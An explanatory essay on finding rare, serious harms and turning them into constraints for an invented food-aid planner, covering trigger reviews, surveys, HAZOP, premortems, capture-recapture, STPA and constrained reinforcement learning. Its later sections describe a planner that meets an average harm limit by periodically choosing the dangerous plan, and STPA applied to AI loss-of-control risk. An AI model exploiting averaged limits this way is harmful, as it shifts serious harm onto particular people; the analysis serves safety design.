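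Language models have made some of this easier. For *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs*, Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues (2026) interviewed two experts at Siemens for 60 to 90 minutes each and used their advice to build an agent that plots engineering data. They turned clear rules into program code and put looser design principles into the model's instructions. The agent's output averaged 2.60 out of 3, against 0.85 for a language model that could look up reference material but had no expert rules. A current model would probably also be able to state that cholera patients need fluids, a fact no one had put into MYCIN.

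An expert can spot a bad chart at once, but not a missing rule about a checkpoint. In *4D-ARE*, Yu and Zhao (2026) designed an agent for bank managers and found that experts still explain their judgments with "I just see the pattern". They criticize older knowledge engineering for assuming that people could make such knowledge fully explicit.

Language models don't remove the need for upkeep either. If local rules went out of date as fast as XCON's, an agency with 200 of them would have to revise about two a week. Each rule therefore needs a review date, the name of someone responsible for it and a note of what would make it obsolete, such as the checkpoint moving. When the date passes, the planner should prompt that person to check the road before it drops the rule or keeps enforcing it.

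## Which methods find rare but serious harms

Giving every rule an owner and a review date keeps the rules current but doesn't uncover dangers that nobody has raised. Interviews about remembered incidents seldom uncover them either. The invented food agency could also collect incident reports, search its records for signs of harm, survey the people who walk the road, run a formal hazard study, or ask its staff to imagine a disaster.

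These methods are hard to compare because a method can "work" by finding many harms, by finding the severe ones, or by finding harms before they happen. Most studies measure only how many harms a method finds. By that measure, a team that lists 40 ways rice could get wet scores higher than a team that lists three dangers, even if one of the three is that soldiers at a checkpoint will assault women.

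### Reports, records and harm in hospitals

Some of the clearest evidence on past harm comes from hospitals, which keep a record of every patient whether or not anybody reports a mistake. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten*, looked for *adverse events*, injuries that medical care causes or contributes to. They took 795 patients from three American hospitals with well-established safety programmes and compared three methods:

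- In *voluntary reporting*, staff file a report when they notice that something has gone wrong.
- *Automated indicators* are computer searches of the codes that a hospital enters when a patient leaves.
- In a *trigger review*, nurses or pharmacists search the patient's record for clues, such as an antidote or an abnormal test result. Each clue prompts them to check for an injury, and a physician signs off on the result.

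| Harm to the patient | Trigger review | Automated indicators | Voluntary reports | All events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 328 | 30 | 2 | 360 |
| Permanent | 8 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Needed life-saving treatment | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Death | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 354 | 35 | 4 | 393 |

The trigger review found 90% of the events, but the total includes only events that at least one of the three methods found. If all three missed some, the true share must be lower. At one hospital, a physician-led team also reviewed each patient's complete medical history, which gives a more independent standard. By that standard, the trigger review identified 94.9% of the patients who had suffered harm, the automated indicators 5.8%, and voluntary reports none.

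The pattern differs for deaths, where the automated indicators found as many as the trigger review did, but eight deaths are too few to rank the methods. The figures in each row add up to the total, so either no two methods found the same event or the paper credits each event to only one method. In the second case, the trigger review may have caught more of the deaths than the table shows. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed this trigger tool, paid for part of the study, and all the researchers had ties to it.

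A later review of 14 studies covering 22,589 records, *Comparing rates of adverse events detected in incident reporting and the Global Trigger Tool*, confirms the gap between the methods. On average, incident systems contained 7.0% of the events that trigger reviews had found. The median was 3.9%; a few studies with much higher rates, up to 37.4%, raised the average. Sharek (2012) writes in *The Emergence of the Trigger Tool as the Premier Measurement Strategy for Patient Safety* that reports take time to write, staff often expect punishment for them, and nurses file far more of them than physicians do.

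This ranking applies to common harms and can reverse for rare ones. In Classen's hospitals, a third of admissions involved at least one adverse event, so even a small sample of records contained plenty. Sharek gives the recommended workload for a trigger review as 20 records a month, or 240 a year. If a hospital admits 40,000 patients a year and one in 10,000 suffers some terrible injury, there are four cases, and the chance that the 240 records include any of them is about 2.4%. Voluntary reporting covers all 40,000 patients. Even if staff have only a 7% chance of reporting each case, the chance that they report at least one is 25%. If they have a 50% chance of reporting each case, it is 94%.

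This may be why the review of 14 studies recommends incident systems for detecting rare, serious and new types of event, although the review only counted the events in those systems. The calculation suggests that the food agency should keep an open channel for reports even if few people use it.

The agency could also adapt the trigger idea by checking its own records for signs such as a household that stops collecting food, a woman who starts sending her brother, or an unusual number of people who register but never arrive. None of these proves that anyone has come to harm, and most will have ordinary explanations. But they would give the protection officer a reason to ask, just as an antidote in a patient's record gives a nurse a reason to read further. A local clinic could add the number of injuries it treats after each distribution, as long as the totals it shares are large enough to hide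 individual patients.

### Violence that people hide

Hospital records cover only people who were treated, so an assault on a road may leave no record. Palermo, Bleck and Peterman (2014), in *Tip of the Iceberg*, analysed surveys from 24 countries and found that about 7% of women who had experienced gender-based violence had reported it to a formal source, such as the police or a health service. Most of those surveys did not take place in emergencies, where reporting is often even harder.

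Lindsay Stark, Alastair Ager and their colleagues have tried to get round this silence in northern Uganda and Liberia with the *neighbourhood method*. Interviewers ask each woman in a sample about violence against herself and against women she knows well, such as her sisters or neighbours. She can mention an assault without saying that it happened to her, and each interview covers several people.

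The extra coverage makes a survey much more likely to find rare harms. Suppose the agency surveys 300 women who each made 24 journeys for food last year, on a road where one journey in 10,000 ends in an assault. If the women speak only about themselves, the survey covers 7,200 journeys and has a 51% chance of finding at least one assault. If each woman also speaks about five neighbours who made the same journeys, and no two women describe the same neighbour, the survey covers 43,200 journeys and the chance rises to 99%. If the women know about only half of the assaults on their neighbours, the chance of finding at least one is still 92%.

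Neighbours, however, may hear what soldiers do on the road but never learn what a husband does at home. Several may also report the same well-known story, so that it enters the data more than once. The problem is worse with children, because the adult who answers for a child may be the abuser. The interviews can also put people in danger, so the agency would need trained interviewers, privacy, and somewhere to send a woman who asks for help.

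Incident monitoring gives a poor estimate of how often violence happens, because staff record only the cases that reach them, but it can supply details that a survey lacks. An engineer needs to know, for example, that attacks happen at a particular bend in the road, in the late afternoon, on the way home. A survey that finds violence against 4% of women in the district does not show which road a planner should avoid. An agency therefore has reason to use a survey to judge how much its incident records miss, and the records to decide where a constraint should apply.

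### Hazard studies that look ahead

Counting past harm can't help with a site where nobody has yet collected food. Engineers have developed methods for studying a system before it fails, and hospitals have borrowed one of them, *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA). A team lists the steps of a process, asks how each step could fail and what would happen if it did, and usually scores each failure for severity, likelihood and how hard it would be to detect. The team uses the scores to decide which failures to look at first.

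Nada Shebl and colleagues asked separate groups to do an FMEA of the same hospital process. According to a summary by PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, the groups reached different conclusions about what could go wrong and how serious it would be. An agency that ran only one such analysis would have no sign that other people would have scored the process differently.

Severity ratings also varied in a defence project that Caseley, Guerra and Froome describe in *Measuring Hazard Identification*. Two contractors were competing to supply the UK Ministry of Defence with equipment for a vehicle, and each kept its own list of hazards. The lists had 35 hazards in common. The contractors agreed on severity for 23 of these and were one level apart on seven. On two hazards they were three levels apart, with one contractor rating the hazard "negligible" and the other "catastrophic".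 Differences in design explained some of the gaps, since one contractor used more toxic materials, but the project team learned this only by comparing the lists.

Chemical and oil companies mostly use the *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP). A team divides a plant into sections, applies standard prompts such as "no flow" or "high pressure" to each, and asks what could cause the deviation and what it would lead to. The food agency could apply similar prompts to the movement of people. The prompt "late" might lead someone to notice that if the trucks arrive at four o'clock, families will walk home past the checkpoint in the dark.

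HAZOP has rarely been checked against real accidents. In experiments by Suokas, summarized by Caseley and colleagues, it identified 71% of the hazards that appeared in accident reports. This measure is closer to what the agency wants to know than a count of hazards, although accident reports leave out hazards that have not yet caused an accident. In one of Suokas's cases, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

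MacGregor's *Results Matter* reports much larger gaps. MacGregor heads an engineering firm and promotes a rival method, Process Flow Failure Modes (PFFM). Before the meeting, a PFFM analyst follows the flow through the drawings and writes down how each component could fail. MacGregor applied the method to three oil and gas facilities that had already had a HAZOP. In the largest, a refinery coking unit, the HAZOP listed 688 causes of trouble and PFFM listed 1,470.

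The result calls for caution because MacGregor has a stake in it and because the measure counts causes without weighing their severity. PFFM found more than twice as many causes as the HAZOP in the coking unit but led to only about a third more recommendations. Existing safeguards may already have dealt with many of the extra causes, though the company had also carried out some of the HAZOP's recommendations by the time of the later review.

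The causes that the HAZOP teams missed are more informative than the totals. Some teams considered the failure of each pump and valve separately and assumed that this covered a power cut, which can stop several pumps at once. They also assumed that every valve was in the position shown on the drawing. Teams working on food aid could make similar mistakes. A heavy storm can delay the trucks, flood the safer path and keep the patrol away on the same afternoon, and a team that discusses these problems one at a time may judge each one tolerable. Analysts using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which derives constraints from hazards, pay more attention to such interactions.

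PFFM also had gaps. At the first facility, the HAZOP team named five causes missing from MacGregor's prepared list. They concerned where the equipment stood, how often staff cleaned a pipe, and special maintenance problems, and only people who worked there could have known about them. At a gas well, the HAZOP team thought of hailstorms and forest fires. An analyst with good drawings, or a language model with a good map, can prepare a long list of general failures, but a driver still has to supply local facts, such as which bridge floods.

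The order in which people see such a list matters. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment with a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes. The failure was a car that would not start. The full tree had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". People who saw it put about 8% of failures under that seventh branch. Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starter, the ignition and vandalism, to which the first group had given 39% of failures. The share for "all other problems" should therefore have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Car mechanics also underestimated what was missing.

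If protection officers behave like the mechanics, they will add too few dangers when an engineer shows them a draft list and asks, "Is anything missing?" According to MacGregor, HAZOP leaders try to avoid this by leaving the worksheet blank before the meeting, because prepared entries might steer the team. The agency can get the benefits of both a blank worksheet and a prepared list by asking each person for their own list first and showing the prepared one afterwards.

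### What the premortem evidence supports

A *premortem*, which Gary Klein described in 2007, is quicker than a HAZOP. The leader tells the team that the plan has failed spectacularly. Each person works alone to write down reasons for the failure, and then they take turns reading one out until none are left. People who would hesitate to criticize a colleague's plan may find it easier to explain a failure that the leader has already announced.

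*The premortem*, a review of the research, describes a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington in which people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they thought it might happen. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good, but articles about premortems often misreport the result as a 30% improvement in risk identification. Klein wrote that the technique increased people's ability to "correctly identify reasons" by 30%. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), by EFCOG, a group of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, claims an improvement of "up to 30%" in the ability to identify risks.

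Several later trials measured confidence. In a 2010 experiment by Veinott and colleagues, 178 students evaluated a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott tested 53 students with a plan for changing email passwords, and confidence again fell more with a premortem than in a control group. Lower confidence may help a food team that has grown fond of a cheap site, but the team can become less confident without discovering the checkpoint.

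The best test of whether premortems find serious risks is Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan*. As *The premortem* describes it, 101 experienced managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six on a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Each team had 45 minutes to either brainstorm or hold a premortem. Senior faculty members scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both original and plausible. They were also better at identifying the "black swans", potentially catastrophic problems that the planners of the real project had missed.

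This experiment comes unusually close to measuring what the agency cares about, because the black swans were severe and the teams had to foresee them. But the 101 people made up only about 20 teams, all working on the same torpedo. The result shows that a premortem can beat ordinary brainstorming, a weak baseline, but not how it compares with a HAZOP or what share of the serious risks either would find.

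EFCOG looked at 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site, which took about three hours each and together identified 1,232 risks. In the projects that went on to compile a full register of risks, 313 of the 425 entries (74%) came from the premortem. The rest came from later reviews, and roughly the same proportion of them were serious. The premortem's share is high partly because it came first and so got credit for the obvious risks. The register also leaves out any risks that nobody found. The serious risks found in later reviews are a good reason not to stop after the premortem.

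People may also use a premortem to excuse themselves. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 participants, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less overconfident, especially compared with people who imagined succeeding. But they tended to blame causes outside their control, such as bad luck, more than their own skill or effort. A food team might similarly blame an imagined disaster on the rains and the war, and never mention its own decision to save money by unloading on the wrong side of the checkpoint. The leader could ask everyone to include at least one of the agency's own decisions among the causes.

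Identifying a possible cause of failure doesn't help unless the plan changes. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams making computer games. Each team named an average of about 18 reasons their project might fail and nearly as many remedies. Excessive complexity was one of the main reasons, yet few teams simplified their games. The food agency should therefore decide before the meeting who will change the planner to address each accepted danger.

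### Estimating how many hazards nobody found

A team cannot tell from any of these methods when its list is complete, but it can get a rough indication from *capture-recapture*, which biologists use to estimate animal populations. A biologist catches some fish, tags them and releases them. If half the fish in a later catch have tags, the first catch was probably about half of the population.

Two separate teams can do the same with hazards. Suppose one team at the food agency finds 30 hazards, the other finds 24, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it was equally good at finding every other hazard, its 24 hazards are also 40% of the total, which must be 60. In general, if the teams find *N*₁ and *N*₂ hazards and *N*₁₂ of them are the same, the estimated total is

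*N* = *N*₁ × *N*₂ / *N*₁₂ = 30 × 24 / 12 = 60.

Together the teams have found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different hazards, so about 18 remain unseen.

Caseley and colleagues tried this on the two defence contractors. Halfway through the assessment, the contractors had listed 45 and 33 hazards, with 22 in common. Between them they had found 56 of an estimated 67.5 hazards. By the end, they had listed 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common. Between them they had then found 46 of an estimated 47 or so, and each contractor alone had found 85% to 88% of the estimated total. Comparing the lists also showed that one contractor had missed excessive vibration and the other had missed inadequate ventilation, both of which seem like obvious hazards.

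Someone has to decide which hazards on the two lists match, and this decision can change the estimate. One contractor listed a stressful workplace, poor training and poor technical manuals where the other wrote only "human error". In the example with 12 matches, accepting only 10 would raise the estimate to 72, and accepting 15 would lower it to 48.

The formula also assumes that the teams work independently and that no hazards are easier to find than others. Real hazards differ a great deal. Suppose a project has 100 hazards, of which 30 are obvious and 70 obscure. Each team has an 80% chance of finding any obvious hazard and a 10% chance of finding any obscure one. The calculation then goes as follows:

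1. Each team finds on average 24 obvious hazards and 7 obscure ones, which makes 31.
2. The teams share about 19.2 obvious hazards (30 × 0.8 × 0.8) and 0.7 obscure ones (70 × 0.1 × 0.1), which makes 19.9.
3. The estimated total is 31 × 31 / 19.9, or about 48.
4. The teams have found about 42 different hazards, so they believe that six are missing. In fact 58 are.

The estimate is too low because both teams keep finding the same easy hazards, and the large overlap makes their search look thorough.

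The estimate also misses hazards that both teams avoid mentioning, and the figures can't reveal the omission. In the example of the teams that found 30 and 24 hazards, suppose there are 20 more that concern the agency's own staff, such as a guard who demands sex for a place at the front of the queue. If nobody on either team is willing to write these down, the lists and their overlap stay the same, so the estimate is still 60 although the true total is 80.

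The opposite error occurs when the teams divide the work. If one studies the road and the other the warehouse, they will list few of the same hazards, and the formula will give far too high a total. The agency should give both teams the whole problem but choose people with different experience. The officer and the driver could make one list, and a nurse and members of the women's committee another. Two runs of the same language model would be a poor choice, since the model is likely to make the same omissions each time. A model working separately from a human team would be better, though both may still miss whatever nobody has written about.

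The method usually has too little data to estimate the number of the most serious hazards alone. If one team lists six, the other lists four, and only one hazard appears on both lists, the estimated total is 24, but one more match would halve it to 12. To estimate the number of assaults that have already happened, an agency could in principle compare a clinic's list of survivors with the police's. But matching the lists requires names or other identifying details, and a combined list of survivors is dangerous to create. Women who avoid the clinic may also avoid the police for the same reasons, which would again make the estimate too low.

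The agency should therefore treat the result as a warning that harms may be missing, never as proof that the list is complete. A small overlap between the harms found by two teams that studied the whole problem is good evidence that the list is incomplete. A large overlap may mean that the search was thorough or that the teams think alike. The agency can learn more by asking a third team with a different background than by refining the formula.

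The methods fail in different places, so the agency gains more from combining two unlike ones than from repeating the one it knows best.

| Method | What it is good at | Evidence | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary incident reports | Unusual events anywhere in the organization, with details of time and place | Held 7% on average of the events that trigger reviews found in 14 studies | Harms that people do not notice or are afraid to report |
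| Automated indicators | Cheap comparisons between sites | 35 of 393 events in the study by Classen and colleagues, including four of eight deaths | Anything that nobody entered as a code |
| Trigger review | Common harms and how often they happen | 354 of the same 393 events | Harms too rare for the sample or absent from the records |
| Neighbourhood survey | Violence that victims do not report to officials | Use in northern Uganda and Liberia | Violence that neighbours do not know about, and exact locations |
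| FMEA | Single failures in a familiar process | Separate groups reached different conclusions about the same process | Failures outside the team's experience |
| HAZOP | Deviations from a well-documented design | Found 71% of the hazards in accident reports in Suokas's experiments | Several failures at once, and plans that do not match reality |
| Fault tree | Tracing how a known failure could come about | People greatly underestimated the missing branches | Causes left off the diagram |
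| Premortem | Doubts that people hesitate to voice | Beat brainstorming in Gallop's experiment, including on catastrophic risks | Causes within the team's own control |
| Two teams and capture-recapture | Showing that a list is incomplete | Tried on two defence contractors by Caseley and colleagues | Subjects that both teams avoid |

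## Side constraints and reward terms

Before the invented food planner can use a listed hazard, such as "Soldiers at the school checkpoint assault women", someone must turn it into either a condition the planner can check or a number it can add to its objective. Safety engineers have a procedure for turning hazards into conditions. Choosing between a condition and a number is harder, and depends partly on mathematics and partly on an old dispute in moral philosophy.

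### From a loss to a constraint

The procedure is *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when nothing has broken. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give the example of car ferries in Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The ferries' motion triggered the device, and the service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Similarly, according to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), an AI system may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to hazards.

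An analysis has four steps:

1. Name the *losses*, the *hazards* and the *constraints* that rule the hazards out. A loss is anything that stakeholders find unacceptable to lose, such as a life. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions.
2. Draw the *control structure*, which shows who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back.
3. List the *unsafe control actions*, which are instructions that would lead to a hazard in a particular context, and turn each into a constraint.
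4. Work out *loss scenarios*, which explain why an unsafe instruction might occur, or why a safe one might go wrong on the way.

The food agency might begin with three losses: someone suffers violence on the way to or from a distribution, an eligible household gets no food, and a person who warned the agency suffers reprisals. An engineer working alone would probably miss the third, so the result of the analysis depends on who takes part. In STPA, stakeholders can name any loss, and *E-LENS* (2025), which uses the method to check the ethics of AI systems, includes loss of fairness.

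A hazard has to be something the agency can influence. Leveson and Thomas point out that engineers at a nuclear plant can't control the wind, but they can control whether radioactive material escapes. Similarly, the agency can't control how soldiers behave, so "violent soldiers" describes the environment. The hazard is that recipients have to pass armed men to collect their food. A hazard should also be a state that the system never needs to be in, which excludes "families walk to the site". Its description shouldn't contain the word "unsafe", because the description is meant to define what unsafe means. The ban on "significant harm" in Standard 8.3 has the same weakness.

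The first constraint reverses the hazard: recipients must be able to collect food without passing armed men. If prevention fails and armed men appear on a route, a second constraint requires the agency to find out and protect the people already walking there.

In the agency's control structure, the planner assigns sites and times, the food team instructs the drivers, and information comes back through attendance lists, the clinic and the protection officer. An instruction can be unsafe in four ways, which Leveson and Thomas maintain are the only ones. The table applies all four to the planner.

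| How the instruction goes wrong | Unsafe control action | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Giving it causes the hazard | The planner assigns a site when every route to it passes armed men | The planner must not assign a site unless a usable route avoids armed men |
| Not giving it causes the hazard | The planner fails to withdraw a site after the officer has marked its road as unacceptable | The planner must withdraw any site whose road the officer has marked |
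| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The planner sends the trucks so late that families walk home after dark | The planner must schedule the trucks so that the last family gets home in daylight |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The planner ends a patrol while people are still carrying food home | The planner must keep the patrol on the road until the last recipients are home |

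Each unsafe action in the table refers to the true state of the road. At the fourth step, analysts look for reasons why the planner's data might differ from that state. The checkpoint may have moved on Tuesday while the planner's map dates from last month, or the planner may treat an empty incident table as proof of a safe road. These scenarios lead to further constraints, such as counting a road assessment more than a week old as missing. The officer's tea sellers also belong at this step. Their absence from the bend isn't itself a hazard, but it is useful feedback, and the control structure has no channel for it because nobody has the job of passing it on.

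### How STPA compares with older methods

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found everything the older methods found and much that those methods missed, in less time and for less money. Comparisons by other researchers support only part of this.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, trained 21 students in STPA, FMEA and fault trees. Three groups of seven analysed the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system, and each group used each method once. STPA produced 44% of the students' reported safety requirements, FMEA 33% and fault trees 23%. STPA also took the longest, averaging 116 minutes against 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees, though the students had little experience with any of the methods. The percentages are shares of the reported requirements,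 so they don't measure how much of a complete list each method would find.

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied both methods to a car system that warns the driver of a collision and then brakes. The STPA analysis produced 22 hazards and the FMEA analysis 21. Eight of the FMEA hazards had no match in the STPA list. The paper's item-by-item comparison shows 11 STPA hazards with no FMEA match, although its summary diagram gives nine. The STPA analysis gave more detail about causes, particularly missing or delayed signals, but STPA has no step for ranking hazards by severity.

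The lack of a ranking matters because an analysis can produce hundreds of scenarios. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) covers 62 studies, of which three quarters used FMEA and about a tenth used STPA. In the one study that used both on the same treatment, FMEA gave 132 ways to fail, while STPA gave 83 unsafe control actions with 472 causal scenarios. Somebody then has to decide which scenarios to deal with first. In *A prospective hazard analysis of real-time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, an outside team chose the scenarios that most interested the hospital department, partly because of recent experience. A food agency that chose this way would put the dangers it already knew first.

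Hindmarsh and colleagues also found that most of the recommended remedies were new procedures, checks and training, which add to the workload. Few teams redesigned the process to remove the source of the danger. The food agency would make the same mistake if it responded to every scenario by adding a form and never considered bringing the food closer.

### STPA on AI systems

Researchers have recently started to use STPA on AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies it to the most advanced models and turns hazards into constraints in the usual way, by reversing them. One constraint requires safeguards to match the deployed model's actual capabilities at all times. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives language models some of the repetitive work of STPA.

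In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) studied a robot that holds patients in position for a breast X-ray when they are too weak to hold the position themselves. Clinicians, robot engineers and patient representatives described the procedure together. Many of the hazards came from someone acting too early, two actions being out of step, or someone misreading what the robot was doing, rather than from broken parts. The team's new requirements made safety depend less on people reacting correctly at the right moment. The robot is still a prototype, so the study shows that the method can produce sensible requirements but not that patients are safer.

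In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) analysed a simulated delivery drone that had learned to fly by *reinforcement learning* (trial and error guided by a reward). One constraint required it to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. With a single tree and no wind, the drone got past the tree in all 20 test flights, but came closer than 0.25 metres while doing so. Counting only successful flights would not have revealed this violation. In a wind of 9 metres per second, the success rate fell to 55%. The team then added wind to the training and changed the reward to penalise flying too close to obstacles, but did not report how the retrained drone performed.

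The penalty is weaker than the constraint it came from, because a drone will still take a short cut if the reward for it is larger than the penalty.

### A limit on harm and a price on harm

The standard model of a system that makes repeated decisions under a safety limit is the *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process has *states* (where families live and which roads are open), *actions* (assigning a site), probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each action. A *policy*, π, is a rule for choosing actions. The constrained version, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits to a 1999 work by Altman, adds a second quantity and a limit on it. Researchers call the second quantity a "cost", but "harm" is clearer when the reward is itself a saving of money. The problem is then to

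maximize *R*(π) subject to *H*(π) ≤ *d*,

where *R* is the expected total reward, *H* the expected total harm and *d* the limit.

Both totals usually *discount* the future, so each step counts slightly less than the one before. Even at a discount of 1% per distribution round, an assault 69 rounds from now counts half as much as one today. The agency has no good reason to treat later victims as less important, and it can avoid the problem by setting a limit for each round.

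A common way to solve the problem is to convert the limit into a price. The software looks for

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of *R*(π) − λ(*H*(π) − *d*),

where λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*. For any given λ, the best policy is the one that earns the most after paying λ for each unit of harm. If that policy exceeds the limit, λ goes up. If harm is below the limit, λ comes down, though never below zero. At the solution, λ shows what the limit costs, because it is the extra reward that the system could earn for each unit by which somebody relaxed the limit. A harm that nobody wrote down has a price of zero.

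A fixed penalty has the same form as the multiplier, but a person sets its weight in advance and the weight doesn't change. Whether the resulting plan is safe depends on how much reward the alternatives offer.

### Two plans for 10,000 households

Suppose the invented planner has to serve 10,000 households. Plan A uses the site beyond the checkpoint, costs $4.00 per household and leads to five expected assaults per round. Plan B uses a safer site, costs $5.50 per household and leads to 0.2 expected assaults per round. Plan B costs $15,000 more and prevents 4.8 assaults, or $3,125 for each assault prevented. The planner picks plan A unless its penalty per assault is higher than $3,125.

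Now suppose higher fuel prices raise the cost of plan B to $8.00. Plan B then costs $40,000 more than plan A, and the break-even penalty becomes about $8,333. The table shows what happens to an agency that had set its penalty at $5,000.

| | Plan A | Plan B at $5.50 | Plan B at $8.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery cost | $40,000 | $55,000 | $80,000 |
| Expected assaults | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cost plus $5,000 per assault | $65,000 | $56,000 | $81,000 |
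| Meets a limit of 0.5 assaults | No | Yes | Yes |

With the penalty, the planner switches from plan B to plan A because fuel has become more expensive, although the road past the checkpoint is as dangerous as before. With a limit of 0.5, it stays with plan B at either price. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) reports the same difficulty in industrial control, where the right penalty is hard to find and doesn't guarantee that the system respects the constraint.

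If a penalty applies only to harm above the limit, whether it keeps the planner within the limit depends partly on its shape. According to *CSPO* (2026), a smooth penalty, such as the square of the excess, generally enforces the limit exactly only as its size goes to infinity. In the example, if the agency can mix the two plans, each extra assault it tolerates saves $3,125. With a penalty of $10,000 times the square of the excess, the planner goes over the limit by about 0.16 assaults, because a small excess adds almost no penalty. Multiplying the penalty by ten reduces the overshoot to 0.016 but doesn't eliminate it. A penalty that rises in a straight line from the limit eliminates the overshoot if its rate is above $3,125 per assault, so the agency still has to know roughly what it costs to prevent an assault.

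A penalty always yields a plan, however bad, but a limit may rule out every plan. This can happen if, for example, every road passes a checkpoint. The planner will then either return nothing or keep increasing the weight it puts on violations indefinitely. An agency that uses a limit therefore has to decide beforehand who takes over when the planner finds no acceptable site.

Both tools also depend on the estimate of five assaults. If the planner's figures come from official reports, and these include only 7% of assaults (about the reporting rate in the surveys from 24 countries), plan A appears to cause 0.35 assaults per round, which is under the limit of 0.5. The agency has to correct the estimate for unreported assaults before using it in either tool.

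### When the software finds the limit by trial and error

Many learning systems adjust the price of harm, λ, during training. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes a method that trains the system on the reward minus λ times the harm, while a second process updates λ. Suppose the food planner has a limit of 0.5 expected assaults and plan B costs $5.50. After each round, the price rises by $500 for every expected assault above the limit or falls by $500 for every one below it.

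1. The price starts at zero, so the planner picks plan A. That plan exceeds the limit by 4.5 assaults, and the price rises to $2,250.
2. This is still below $3,125, so the planner picks plan A again and the price rises to $4,500.
3. The planner now picks plan B, which is 0.3 assaults below the limit. The price falls by $150 a round.
4. When the price drops to $3,000, plan A comes back for one round and pushes it up to $5,250.

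From then on, the planner repeats a cycle of 15 rounds of plan B and one round of plan A. Average harm over the cycle is (15 × 0.2 + 5) / 16 = 0.5, which is exactly the limit, but five assaults are expected among the people who walk to the sixteenth distribution. The planner is working as programmed. The mathematics allows policies that choose at random, and picking plan A one time in 16 is the optimal way to satisfy a limit on the average.

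An agency that wants plan B every time has to apply the limit to each round separately and forbid the planner to choose by lottery. It should also let the penalty weight settle in a simulation, because live trials would put real people on the road in the first two rounds. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that methods of this kind don't guarantee that the limit is met until training has converged. Constrained policy optimization, a method from 2017, instead keeps the planner within the limit, or close to it, at each update. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) tests eight such algorithms on problems from operations research, the field that includes food distribution planning. When one of these algorithms breaks a constraint, it stops pursuing the reward and only reduces the harm until it is back within the limit.

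### What an average hides

Averaging over places has the same problem as averaging over rounds. Suppose the agency works in ten districts, each with 10,000 households and the same two plans, and limits the average to 0.7 expected assaults per district. The planner can use plan A in one district and plan B in the other nine. The average is then (5 + 9 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.68, which meets the limit and saves $15,000. Nearly three quarters of the expected assaults are in the one district with plan A. The planner will choose the district where plan A saves the most, which may well be the most remote and least protected.

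A *limit per group* prevents this. If each district has to stay below 0.5, plan A is ruled out everywhere. But risk can also be concentrated within a district. Plan B's 0.2 expected assaults amount to one per 50,000 households served if everyone shares the risk equally, but one per 2,500 if they all fall on a single village of 500 households. Using smaller groups reveals more of this concentration, but the agency then needs to know which group uses which road and has fewer cases from which to estimate each rate. For some groups, such as an ethnic minority, a list of who walks where could itself be dangerous.

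Other limits deal with how harm varies from round to round, which a limit on the average doesn't capture. Plan B's average of 0.2 could come from scattered, independent assaults or from armed men attacking 20 people at once in one round out of 100.

A *limit on the probability of any violation* caps the chance that a round includes at least one assault. That chance is about 18% with scattered assaults and 1% with the mass attack. A limit of 5% would therefore rule out the scattered assaults but allow a plan that sometimes ends in an attack on 20 people, because the limit doesn't account for how many people are hurt in a round. Whether a plan meets the limit also depends on how much activity the limit covers. If ten districts each have an 18% chance of a scattered assault, the chance of at least one across all ten is about 86%.

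*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) measures how bad the worst cases are. At the 95% level, it is the average harm in the worst 5% of rounds. With the mass attack, 1% of rounds have 20 assaults and the rest have none, so the worst 5% average four. With scattered assaults, the figure is about 1.4. A CVaR limit of two would allow the plan with scattered assaults but rule out the one with the mass attack.

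| Limit on | Scattered assaults | Rare mass attack | What the agency has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected assaults per round | 0.2 | 0.2 | The average rate |
| Expected assaults in each group | Depends on who uses the road | Depends on who uses the road | Each group's routes and rate |
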